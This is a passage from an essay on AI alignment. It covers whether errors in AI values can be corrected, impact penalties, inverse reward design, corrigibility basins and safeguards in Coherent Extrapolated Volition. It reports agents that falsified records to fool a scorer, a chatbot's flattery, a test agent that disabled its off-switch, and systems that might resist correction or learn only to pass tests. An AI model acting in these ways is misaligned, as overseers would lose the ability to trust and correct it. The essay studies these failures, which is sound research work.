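One reading is that correction works. People noticed each problem without knowing beforehand exactly what to look for. The developers of GPT-4o and Grok stopped the behaviour within days and improved the process that had failed. OpenAI began treating flattery and similar problems as reasons to block a release, and xAI added more monitoring and checks. If each error makes the next correction faster, a society that keeps revising its systems' values may become safer over time, even though it never gets those values exactly right.

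The other reading is that correction has worked because the systems were still weak. ChatGPT could give terrible advice, but a person had to act on it. Grok couldn't stop xAI from switching it off when it insulted people. Neither system controlled anything its developers needed in order to correct it. On this reading, these corrections are weak evidence that developers could correct a system that can act without people, copy itself or interfere with its own records.

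The Hugging Face incident gives the second reading some support. The falsified records damaged the ability to correct in a small way, and investigators had to allow for this when working out what had happened. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues saw no case where the agents reasoned about deceiving people this way. But a false record can mislead a human investigator whatever its purpose. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

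Both readings predict that people would successfully correct weak systems, so these successes aren't evidence for one over the other. Even a much longer record wouldn't settle the question, because if each error had a 1% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, there would still be a 37% chance of getting through 100 errors without one. Measuring whether the share of damage that lasts grows as systems become more capable would be more informative.

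Four cases are too few to show such a trend, and the more capable systems weren't consistently harder to correct. Facebook's ranking formula was by far the simplest of these systems, with no ability to plan or resist correction, yet it took the longest to correct. The company depended on the engagement it produced, and publishers and political parties had adapted to it. OpenAI's agents were far more capable, but nobody's business depended on letting them continue. A highly capable system that many people depended on could be harder to correct than any of these.

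## Conservative interim goals

How much damage outlasts a correction depends partly on which value the system was optimizing before it. When designers choose an interim value, they can therefore consider how much harm it would do if it turned out to be wrong, as well as how likely it is to be right. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the problem as a repeated game in which designers give a system an objective, the system optimizes it, and the designers correct it. The system should do well by the correct objective over the whole game, so it must not destroy in an early round what a later one will need. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment under a mistaken objective fails this test, however quickly its designers fix the objective.

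### Putting a price on side effects

The most direct design subtracts a penalty for changing the rest of the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it in this general form:

**total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)**

The baseline is the state of the world that counts as undisturbed, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A system that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. A system penalized with a suitable λ will break the eggs, since there is no other way to make the omelette, but it will walk around a vase, since the detour takes little effort.

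An obvious choice for d is whether the system can still get back to the baseline. But breaking a single vase already makes that impossible, so the system can break ninety-nine more for free. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

**d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)**

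In the simplest version, R(x, s) is the probability that the system could get from x to s if it tried. The formula counts only losses, because it replaces any gain with zero.

*Attainable utility* measures damage by how well the system could still pursue each goal on a list. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that nobody can mend, and the list has one goal per vase, which is to keep it intact. The three measures then give very different penalties:

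| Vases broken | Can't return to baseline | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for the first broken vase because half of all possible combinations of broken and intact vases include that vase intact, and those can no longer be reached. Each further broken vase rules out half of the remaining combinations, so after ten, breaking another adds almost nothing to the penalty. Attainable utility looks right here only because its list of goals happens to match what matters about the room. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them. That would help, but it requires some of the knowledge about values that the penalty was supposed to replace.

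### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues turn attainable utility into a complete rule. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the system could do at goal i if it took action a now and pursued goal i from then on. The system maximizes

**R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)**

where R is the objective its designers gave it and "nothing" means pausing for one step.

Suppose a robot can carry a box through a paint store or around it. The shortcut earns a reward of 1 and the long way 0.8. The robot could score 10 on each of three other goals if it paused. After the shortcut, which spills paint, it could score 10, 4 and 2, a total change of 14 out of 30. After the long way, it could score 10, 10 and 9, a change of 1 out of 30. Subtracting λ times these fractions from the rewards, with λ = 0.67, leaves 0.69 for the shortcut and 0.78 for the long way, so the robot goes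 around. If λ is below about 0.46, it takes the shortcut.

Designers can write the list of goals without knowing the correct objective. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the listed goals were random scores for the states of a small grid world, and as few as five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would stay stuck. The researchers suggest this works because unrelated goals tend to depend on the same things. For example, spilled paint is a problem for anyone who wants a clean floor, whatever their reason.

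This gives some support to the reply to premise 4, because it suggests that a system can protect a value it doesn't know. But random goals in a grid world cover every square, while outside a grid world they can only refer to things the system represents. If the system has no concept of whether users trust each other, no goal on its list will depend on that trust, and the system can destroy that trust without penalty.

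The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If a system is about to be shut down, hiding from its operators lets it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. This counts as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a test with an off-switch, the version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch, because it missed most of the effect of staying on.

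Choosing λ remains difficult. With λ above 1, the agents never reached their goal, because reaching it ended the episode and their ability to pursue anything else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises the penalty after each observed harm and lowers it after safe actions. This controls the long-run rate of harm, but the adjustment comes too late to prevent a first irreparable mistake.

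### Compared with what?

Every penalty of this kind needs a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues found that the natural choices can create bad incentives of their own.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the system started | The system takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, because a customer is about to eat it and nobody could reverse that |
| The world if the system had never acted | The system saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have done |
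| The world if the system paused now | In a car on a winding road, pausing means a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so the system can spill it for free |

The grid-world tests confirmed the sushi and vase failures. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both, provided the measure also included delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues foresee the car problem with this better baseline. They suggest comparing with a sensible default, such as following the road, but note that a default that works for every task is hard to define.

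A penalty can be slightly wrong in the same ways as the value it is meant to protect. It can still be useful, because a flawed objective and a flawed penalty do harm together only where the penalty misses damage that the objective encourages, and the two may have different flaws. But a strong optimizer searches for actions that score well on both, including those where both are wrong.

### Holding everything else fixed

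An ideal impact penalty would stop a system from changing anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this would prevent overoptimization if the proxy scores the attributes it includes exactly as true value would with every omitted attribute at its starting level (Proposition 2). Because the omitted attributes stay at that level, the proxy equals true value in every state the system can reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value.

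The guarantee doesn't depend on how fast or how hard the robot optimizes, so it would answer premises 2 and 3 as well as premise 4. But it doesn't ensure any gain. The recommendation platform described earlier used all its resources to start with 1 each of ad revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. A robot that has to keep diversity and well-being at 7 can't increase revenue or engagement without lowering the other, so true value stays at 16, although 20 is possible. If better technology raised the resource limit from 100 to 148, the robot could increase revenue and engagement to 5 each, and true value would rise to 24.

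Updating the objective removes this limitation. At each review, people put two attributes in the proxy, the one that adds the most true value per unit of resources and the one that adds the least. The robot trades them off against each other and leaves the rest alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best possible outcome (Proposition 5). On the platform it takes two rounds, if the robot finishes each trade before the next review:

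| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The earlier guarantee for regular reviews required the robot to be slow compared with the reviews. This one doesn't, because a fast robot reaches the end of each trade and stops. But people still have to know what every attribute is worth, and Neth adds that someone who can't measure an attribute may be unable to hold it constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe both halves of the scheme as complex challenges to implement.

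Small failures to hold attributes fixed may be tolerable. Suppose the platform has reached its best state and the robot, now maximizing revenue and engagement, lets diversity and well-being slip by 0.1 each. True value falls by only 0.004, compared with 0.34 if each slips by 1. The loss could be far worse for an attribute close to a critical level, such as the town's clean water.

### Reading a goal in its context

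Penalties leave the stated goal unchanged and limit what the system does to pursue it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the system treat the stated goal as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes an objective that favours dirt, and she never thinks of lava. A robot that takes this objective literally may drive straight through lava, which its objective doesn't penalize. Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well where they expect the robot to operate:

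**P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(k × true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the expected setting)**

The number k represents how good the designer is at writing objectives. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true goal from the stated goal. Since the expected setting has no lava, a true goal that penalizes lava heavily explains the designer's choice just as well as one that ignores or rewards it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about the value of lava.

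The robot also has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose lava might be worth −20, 0 or 20 points, each equally likely, and going around it loses 2 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes the average drives through it, while one that plans for the worst case goes around. In simulations, robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the stated reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the robots did worse when the objective relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

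This method addresses errors that show up only in new cases, such as the straight line that the town's system used to value parks. If the system had been given the information that the objective was written for a budget of 100, it would have rated √a + √b as an equally good explanation of the objective, provided that formula was among its candidate goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true goal.

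As Krakovna and colleagues point out, it also doesn't protect against a goal that was wrong in the expected setting. The department that counted papers, for example, made its mistake under ordinary conditions. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

### Planning for several possible values

Suppose a system manages a river valley and doesn't know which of three candidate values is the true one. It can build a dam or repair the old channels.

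| Candidate value | Dam | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Good harvests | 10 | 3 |
| Protection from floods | 9 | 3 |
| A living river | −100 | 2 |

If the candidates are equally likely, the dam averages −27 and the repairs 2.7. The worst case is −100 for the dam and 2 for the repairs. Both methods choose the repairs here, but averaging may not be cautious enough in other cases.

If the true value is a living river with probability p, and the other two candidates share the remaining probability equally, the dam averages 9.5 − 109.5p and the repairs average 3 − p. The dam therefore has the higher average once p falls below about 6%.

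| Probability of "a living river" | Average for dam | Average for repairs | Average picks | Worst case picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −27.0 | 2.7 | Repairs | Repairs |
| 20% | −12.4 | 2.8 | Repairs | Repairs |
| 4% | 5.1 | 3.0 | Dam | Repairs |
| 0.5% | 9.0 | 3.0 | Dam | Repairs |

Averaging favored the repairs at first because the probability of a living river was high enough, not because averaging avoids disasters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that maximizing the average over several values is the same as maximizing one value, their mean. So the system still pursues a single interim value, which includes the probabilities. If adequate reflection would give a living river a probability of 7% and the system gives it 5%, that small error is enough to make the system build the dam.

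Worst-case planning cannot make this error because it ignores probabilities, but for the same reason it gives very unlikely candidates too much influence. It would still choose the repairs if the chance that a living river matters were one in a billion, and anyone could block any plan by adding an absurd candidate to the list.

It also depends on where each candidate puts its zero. Adding 200 to both scores for a living river makes them 100 and 202. This candidate still scores the repairs 102 points higher than the dam, and the averages rank the plans as before. But the worst case is now 9 for the dam and 3 for the repairs, so the system builds the dam. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, which means the system again needs a baseline. One solution is to have every candidate give the same score to some reference outcome, such as the initial state. A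 later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also lists comparison with a reference point among the ways to plan cautiously.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) offers a compromise between planning for the average case and planning for the worst. Its agent is unsure how the world works, including what rewards it will get. It collects its most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 99%, and plans for the worst case among them. The same rule can be applied to uncertainty about values. In the valley, a 99% pessimist chooses the repairs if there is a 4% chance that a living river matters, and the dam if the chance is 0.5%. The rule excludes absurd candidates, but it also excludes a real concern if someone has set its probability too low.

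### Asking when unsure

Cohen and Hutter's agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. At each step it picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero, the lowest possible reward.

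Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause any event up to a chosen level of complexity, even if the designers never describe those events. If an event has never happened, a model in which it ends all reward fits the evidence as well as one in which it is harmless, so a pessimistic enough agent takes the first model into account.

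This is valuable in an interim goal because avoiding unprecedented events doesn't require the rewards to be right. But the agent is an idealization that nobody could run in full, and the proof assumes that the true world is among its models. The protection also stops covering a kind of event once the mentor has caused one, and it never covers harms that are already common. For example, it wouldn't stop a department that has always published some thin papers from publishing more.

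A more direct rule would be for the system to ask humans whenever the candidate values conflict. In the valley, two of them favour the dam and one favours the repairs, so the system would ask. But values conflict on almost every decision, and a system that always asked would use up the human attention it was meant to save. It could instead ask only about plans that score terribly under at least one candidate. It would then start on the repairs, which score above zero under every candidate and don't rule out building a dam later, while asking about the dam.

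### Tasks with an end

The simplest conservative goal is a small job. The system might have to clear one blocked channel, rather than manage the valley, and then stop. It has until Friday, one digger and a fixed amount of fuel. It scores 1 if it finishes within those limits and 0 if it doesn't. People can change what they ask for between jobs, and the fuel limits how much damage any one job can do.

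Such a goal is much less fragile than an open-ended one, because the system gains nothing by clearing a second channel. But the system can still try to make success more certain, as the department with a target range could, so it needs limits on its methods as well as on its result. The system's effects can also continue after it stops. A cleared channel may carry water away from a neighbouring farm for years.

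Small jobs can also add up. If a company gives a system 10,000 of them in a month, whoever chooses the jobs is pursuing an open-ended goal, and the system only carries them out. This is an improvement if people choose the jobs and understand the overall result, but if another AI system chooses them, that system's interim values are the ones that matter. Some work, such as running an electricity grid, also has no natural end.

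### Interim aims for a whole society

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that would destroy its long-term potential. It should then spend a period he calls the Long Reflection considering what kind of future would be best, before taking bold steps that it couldn't reverse. The aim resembles attainable utility preservation in that people with very different ideals can all support it, since almost any good future requires someone to be left to bring it about.

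William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), worries that one set of values could become permanent before people have found its mistakes. He favours a morally exploratory world, in which societies try different ways of living and better ideas can win support. Creating such a world requires more than avoiding disaster, because a single stable government could keep humanity safe while leaving people no way to discover that the government's official values were wrong.

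Both aims require a value judgment about which options to keep. A society can't keep open both the option of becoming a permanent dictatorship and the option of changing its government later. Choosing the second means judging that the ability to change one's mind matters more than the ability to give it up. Many people share that value, but it is still a substantive one.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its 2026 constitution, which asks Claude to prioritize human oversight during the current period of AI development. Training may have given a model bad values without the model or anyone else noticing, so the priority is not supposed to depend on the model's own moral reasoning, which could contain the error that people need to correct. A model may disagree openly or refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way. Anthropic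 accepts that this could prevent a model from resisting when resisting would be right.

This conservative goal preserves one option, the ability to correct the system. It addresses the kind of lasting damage that makes all later errors worse. But it doesn't protect the fish in the valley, because a model could accept every correction and still have built the dam the day before. Under the constitution, a model should also take special caution before potentially destructive actions, when pausing to check with someone is most likely to be worth the delay.

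### The costs of leaving things alone

A goal of preserving the present state of the world can also preserve its problems. Attainable utility preservation penalizes curing a disease if the cure greatly increases what the system could do, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change. Defenders can reply that the restraint is temporary and that people remain free to make the changes themselves. This is a good reply if people are able to make them, but some patients may die while people deliberate.

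Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Suppose a drought is drying out the only pool where a species of fish lives, and the system could save the fish by opening a sluice. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing wouldn't penalize the system for letting the fish die, and might penalize it for saving them. Comparing with the starting state would encourage a rescue, but it would also encourage the system to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. In both cases the system prevents an irreversible change that it didn't cause. To know which change to prevent, it has to know that people want the fish to live and the customer to eat.

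Pessimism about values can do better here, because inaction can count as a plan with its own worst case. Suppose doing nothing in the river valley leads to a flood, which scores −80 on protection from floods and 0 on the other two candidates. The worst case for doing nothing is then −80, so the system chooses the repairs. But if inaction must score 0 on every candidate, the system will act only when some plan beats inaction on all of them. If the repairs then scored −1 instead of 2 on a living river, the system would do nothing and the valley would flood.

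### Keeping options open by force

A system could also go too far in protecting options. Krakovna and colleagues discuss *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future surroundings. An agent that maximized empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but also have an incentive to interfere with people, whose actions can close off its options. In the valley, such a system might stop farmers from building on their own land because the buildings would limit what it could do there later.

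The same problem arises for societies. MacAskill describes a lock-in paradox, in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making a whole set of values permanent. An authority that could prevent every irreversible choice would be hard to remove, and its view of which choices count as irreversible would be another interim value.

Penalizing a system for gaining ability helps, because taking control of the valley would greatly change what it could achieve. But the penalty only measures changes in the system's own abilities. If the system persuaded the farmers to stop questioning its decisions, the penalty might be small even if this greatly changed what they could do.

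Another safeguard is to forbid the system from removing options itself, without requiring it to stop others from removing them. The absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's constitution take this form. They forbid Claude to help with certain catastrophic acts but don't require it to prevent those acts, so Claude can always comply by refusing. A system under such a limit has no reason to control the farmers, but it also won't stop one of them from draining the pool. That does little harm in a valley where residents can go to court before the digging starts, but much more where nobody else could act in time.

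## Whether imperfect values correct themselves

A conservative goal limits the effects of an error in values but doesn't correct it. The reply to premise 1 is more hopeful. If it is right, small errors in a system's values shrink instead of growing, and greater capability helps because a more capable system is better at finding its own mistakes.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano makes the best-known case for this claim in *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and keep control, and that also tries to ensure later systems do the same.

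Suppose the head of the department that counts papers has two assistants, Tom and Ana, who both wrongly believe she wants as many papers as possible. Tom wants many papers himself, so he looks for a successor who wants the same. Ana wants whatever the head wants. She knows the head would prefer her to be right, so she asks, listens to the answer, and recruits a successor who will also ask. Christiano argues that AI systems that design other AI systems could differ in the same way. A system like Tom passes on its distorted version of people's preferences, while a system like Ana tries to pass on their real preferences.

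A *basin of attraction* is a set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. If corrigibility has a broad basin, designers only have to get close enough to it. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) titled "Getting close enough", the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly suggests that designers should aim for reliability more than perfection, since an imperfect superintelligence with sound fundamentals would gradually repair itself.

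Christiano thinks the target is easy to hit because a system doesn't need an accurate model of human preferences to predict that people don't want it to lie to them. He also expects more capable systems to predict such things better. Yudkowsky objects that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano replies that judging whether a plan misleads someone is simpler than inventing a plan that does. But his reply mostly concerns situations like those in training, and he grants that a learned wish to be corrected could fail in unfamiliar ones.

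### What has to be right from the start

The basin argument covers a small error only if the wish to be corrected is among the values the system has right, outweighs the values it has wrong, and survives as the system becomes more capable.

A system might accept correction only because it shares people's long-term values and expects correction to serve them. Christiano warns that a slight difference in values would then make the system and the person supervising it adversaries. For example, a system that manages a river valley and cares slightly too much about harvests may resist correction because it expects any correction to reduce harvests. He prefers a system that acts on people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it accept correction.

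A system can also genuinely value being corrected, but too weakly. Suppose the valley system counts defying a correction as a loss of 50 points, and its mistaken value makes a dam worth 10 points more than repairs. If people tell it not to build the dam, it obeys. But if a later version with the same values manages 20 valleys and could build a dam in each, a single act of defiance would gain it 200 points and still lose it only 50, so it would build them anyway.

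The researcher Max Harms proposes training a system to have corrigibility as its only goal, so that it has no other goal to weigh against correction. He suspects that an almost-corrigible system would help people make it fully corrigible, because this goal, unlike most others, gives a system no reason to protect itself from change. But Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no experiments have tested the proposal.

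Christiano calls his picture a simplification. Some small changes to a system would still stop it from correcting itself, so designers have to build systems whose likely errors are harmless.

### When errors shrink and when they grow

Let e be the size of the error in a system's value just after a correction. The error grows by a factor of g before the next correction, which then multiplies it by c:

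**next e = g × c × e**

The error can grow because the system trains successors that copy its values imperfectly, or because it learns from feedback that its own work has influenced. It shrinks from one cycle to the next only if g × c is below 1. In this table the error starts at 1, and every correction removes half of it:

| g | c | g × c | Error after 5 cycles | Error after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
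| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 57.7 |

Each correction removes half the error in every row, but in the last row the corrections fail because the error triples between them. Correcting twice as often would make the error shrink over time if each correction still removed half of it. The error would then grow by a factor of only 1.73 between corrections, so g × c would be 0.87.

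Capability can change both numbers. A system that does more between corrections may have a higher g, and one that helps people find its mistakes should have a lower c. If g rises to 3, each correction has to remove more than two thirds of the error. The basin argument therefore holds only if c falls enough to offset any rise in g. Christiano gives reasons to expect a low c, but he doesn't estimate either number.

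Suppose the edge of the basin is at an error of 2, beyond which the system stops accepting correction. If g is 1.5, an error of 1.2 grows to 1.8 by the next correction, and people can still fix it. If g is 3, the same error grows to 3.6, and the correction comes too late. Faster growth therefore makes the basin narrower, even if the system is just as willing to accept correction at any given level of error.

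### Errors that testing doesn't reveal

Using a single c assumes that people correct all errors equally well. Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that people will quickly fix the errors they can detect and then have nothing to guide them in correcting the rest.

He compares AI developers to someone who builds a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks but don't show how the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For that, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The AI equivalent of the storm comes when a system has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. For example, a system might behave well because it imagines what its overseer would say, but do this only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it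 does. This safeguard would pass every early test but stop working once the system thought it knew more than the overseer about everything.

The recurrence can illustrate his point. Suppose a system has a visible error of 1 and a hidden error of 0.01. Each correction removes 90% of the visible error but doesn't affect the hidden one, and both errors grow by half between corrections.

| Cycles | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
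|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 12 | Almost 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

After three cycles the total error has fallen by 96%, and people who see only the visible part of the error would think they had almost finished correcting it. But the total is larger than it was at the start after twelve cycles.

Gillen adds that corrections can hide errors. Training a system on examples of its bad behaviour may only teach it to pass the tests, which would remove the developers' evidence that anything is wrong.

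A commenter asked why the system couldn't notice such a problem as it emerged and report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen if the change were gradual, but he expects many changes to be sudden, as when someone realises they don't endorse one of their habits. The commenter answered that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to catch each doubt. If AI systems change gradually too, people may have time to correct errors that no early test could have found.

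Gillen concludes that developing advanced AI this way is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining flaws that could pass every test, and he admits that looking for such flaws may lead him to overestimate the risk. His argument better supports the weaker conclusion that a long series of successful corrections reveals little about errors that appear only in new conditions.

### Harm on the way

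The recurrence describes the error in the system's value, not the harm the system does. Suppose the harm in each cycle is proportional to the error. If the error shrinks by a quarter each cycle, the total harm over all cycles is four times the harm in the first. If it shrinks by only 5% each cycle, the total is 20 times as much as in the first.

Harm can also grow while the error shrinks. If the error falls by a quarter each cycle but the system's reach doubles, each cycle does 50% more harm than the one before. After ten cycles, the error is down to 6% of its original size, but the harm per cycle is 58 times greater. To keep harm from growing, people would have to correct the system's values faster than they expanded its reach.

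Self-correction makes a large difference to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 2% in the first cycle. If it stays at 2%, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 cycles is 87%. If the chance per cycle and the error both fall by a quarter each cycle, the total chance is at most 8%, however long the process continues. Most of that risk comes in the first few cycles, so a basin of attraction provides little protection from a system that is already very powerful when people first use it.

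### Overseers with mistaken values

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) points out that a corrigible system moves towards what its overseer wants, and the overseer may be wrong too. An overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, or might not want to hear arguments against their moral beliefs. Dai observes that many powerful people seem to prefer advisers who agree with them. Even a careful overseer could make innocent mistakes about unfamiliar things, such as which changes to make to their own mind or how to treat messages an AI has optimized to persuade them.

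The head of department, for example, thinks good researchers are productive ones. Ana can learn this view perfectly and still be wrong about what makes research good. She will reach the true value only if the head's view also moves towards it. The argument therefore needs a second basin of attraction, around what people would endorse after adequate reflection.

Dai argues that if that second basin exists, it helps both corrigible systems and systems that try to work out human values for themselves, which could also start slightly wrong and converge on the right values. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* defends this possibility, arguing that systems that learn human values converge on them by design.

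One commenter guessed that the basin is broad in some directions and very thin in others. People are less likely to be wrong about general principles of good reasoning than about particular values, and someone with good enough principles can use them to find their other mistakes. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough for this to work. He estimated, generously in his view, that three people were then working full-time on how AI could affect the way people reason about philosophy and revise their values.

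Another commenter suggested that mistaken values matter most if they become permanent, which corrigibility is meant to prevent. Dai replied that an overseer who dislikes criticism could make their own mistakes permanent with a corrigible system's help. A system that had learned values might be safer, if people could inspect what it had learned and see that it had also learned to avoid criticism.

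The process could also settle somewhere bad without anyone noticing. A basin of attraction guarantees that it will settle in a particular place, whether or not that place is good. A third commenter imagined a long series of changes, each acceptable to the people alive at the time, that ended with everyone doing nothing but stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. Nobody would ask for a correction, so the state would be stable.

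### Is a computed value any safer?

The argument against relying on interim values also applies to computed idealization, which tries to find the right values before acting on them. The computed values may also be slightly wrong, and if a system pursues them without revision, the effects of that error have the rest of the future to grow, instead of one correction cycle.

A defender can answer that the computation is meant to produce a much smaller error. Suppose an interim value starts with an error of 1 and loses a quarter of it each cycle, while a computed value has a fixed error of 0.01. The interim value becomes the more accurate of the two after 17 cycles. If each cycle causes harm equal to the error, the interim value causes 4 units of harm in total over all cycles. The computed value causes 0.01 units per cycle indefinitely, so its total harm reaches 4 units after 400 cycles and keeps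 growing.

The computed value is the better choice in this comparison if the early harm could be catastrophic, or if the interim value's error grows instead of shrinking. It is the worse choice if the computation is less accurate than its designers hoped. If the computed value had a fixed error of 0.5, the interim value would become more accurate after three cycles. As the railway example showed, a small average error wouldn't guarantee a small loss.

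Another answer is to delay action until the computation is complete, so that no slightly wrong value does damage in the meantime. But the computation would itself require a very capable system. Yudkowsky imagined it modeling each person's mind in as much detail as the task needed. Such a system would already have an interim value, the goal of predicting people accurately, and might pursue it by invading their privacy or taking resources they need. Yudkowsky also feared that someone less careful would build a powerful AI first, which would limit how long anyone could wait. People who use interim values can also delay, by keeping their systems away from irreversible decisions while they reflect.

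### Safeguards in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the first version of the computation only has to be good enough to answer the question of what should replace it, even if the answer is to shut the whole thing down.

He also wanted the AI to stop when it was too unsure of what people would want. It would measure *spread* (how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are) and *muddle* (how much those wishes contradict each other). If these became too high, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". Where humanity could reasonably develop in several directions, Yudkowsky thought the AI should keep acceptable options open.

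The AI would also try to predict what people would later regret. In his words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." If this worked, it would answer premises 3 and 4 better than any review could, because it would correct errors before people suffered from them.

Finally, programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Yudkowsky would let the programmers shut the process down but not steer it, because adjusting the result to suit themselves would amount to taking over the world.

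| Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The procedure can rewrite itself | Its flaws may lead it to approve of those same flaws |
| The AI stops when it is too uncertain | It may be confidently wrong |
| The AI predicts regret and acts on it early | A mistake about what people want may also distort the regret it predicts |
| A Last Judge approves or rejects the outcome | A bad future may look good, or a good one may look shocking |

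The first three safeguards depend on the extrapolation they are supposed to check. For instance, if the AI overestimates how easily people adapt, it may recommend a future they would hate and also predict that they would get used to it.

The Last Judge is more independent, but the judgment is very hard to make. Yudkowsky notes that someone from 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 horrifying, and he is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people now. A judge who rejects anything horrifying would therefore reject good futures, but learning to overlook horror might lead the judge to approve a terrible one. Because the judge is fallible, repeated attempts also make it more likely that something bad is approved. Yudkowsky suggests a limit of about three attempts, although his reason is that more would give the programmers too much influence over the result.

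A safeguard against large mistakes may also prevent the system from making large corrections. Yudkowsky first proposed that the AI should need much stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Later in the same paper, he worried that such rules would make it too hard to replace a poor first version, and he no longer wanted to build them in from the start unless they avoided this problem.

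Even successful self-correction might not remove the influence of the starting point. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions of what people want could lead to different final definitions, each acceptable by its own standards. He doesn't mind, as long as the result is a good place to live. But if adequate reflection can reach several endpoints, people can't say how far a computed value is from the true one until they decide which endpoint counts as true.

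Yudkowsky also expected a time when programmers would have to set the AI irrevocably in motion. After that, any correction would have to come from the process they had started. Starting it is therefore much more dangerous than revising an interim value, which people can revise again if they remain in control.

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky has since limited the proposal to people who have an extremely advanced AI and are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. Until they have that confidence, they need some other value for their systems to act on. Even in 2004 he guessed that the extrapolation should provide emergency help and a breathing space in which humanity could grow up, and should not decide the future for people.

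On that plan, interim values come before the computation and perhaps after it. Mistakes in the earlier period could affect the later one, because the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates and the judge who approves the result would have spent years living with systems whose values were slightly wrong.
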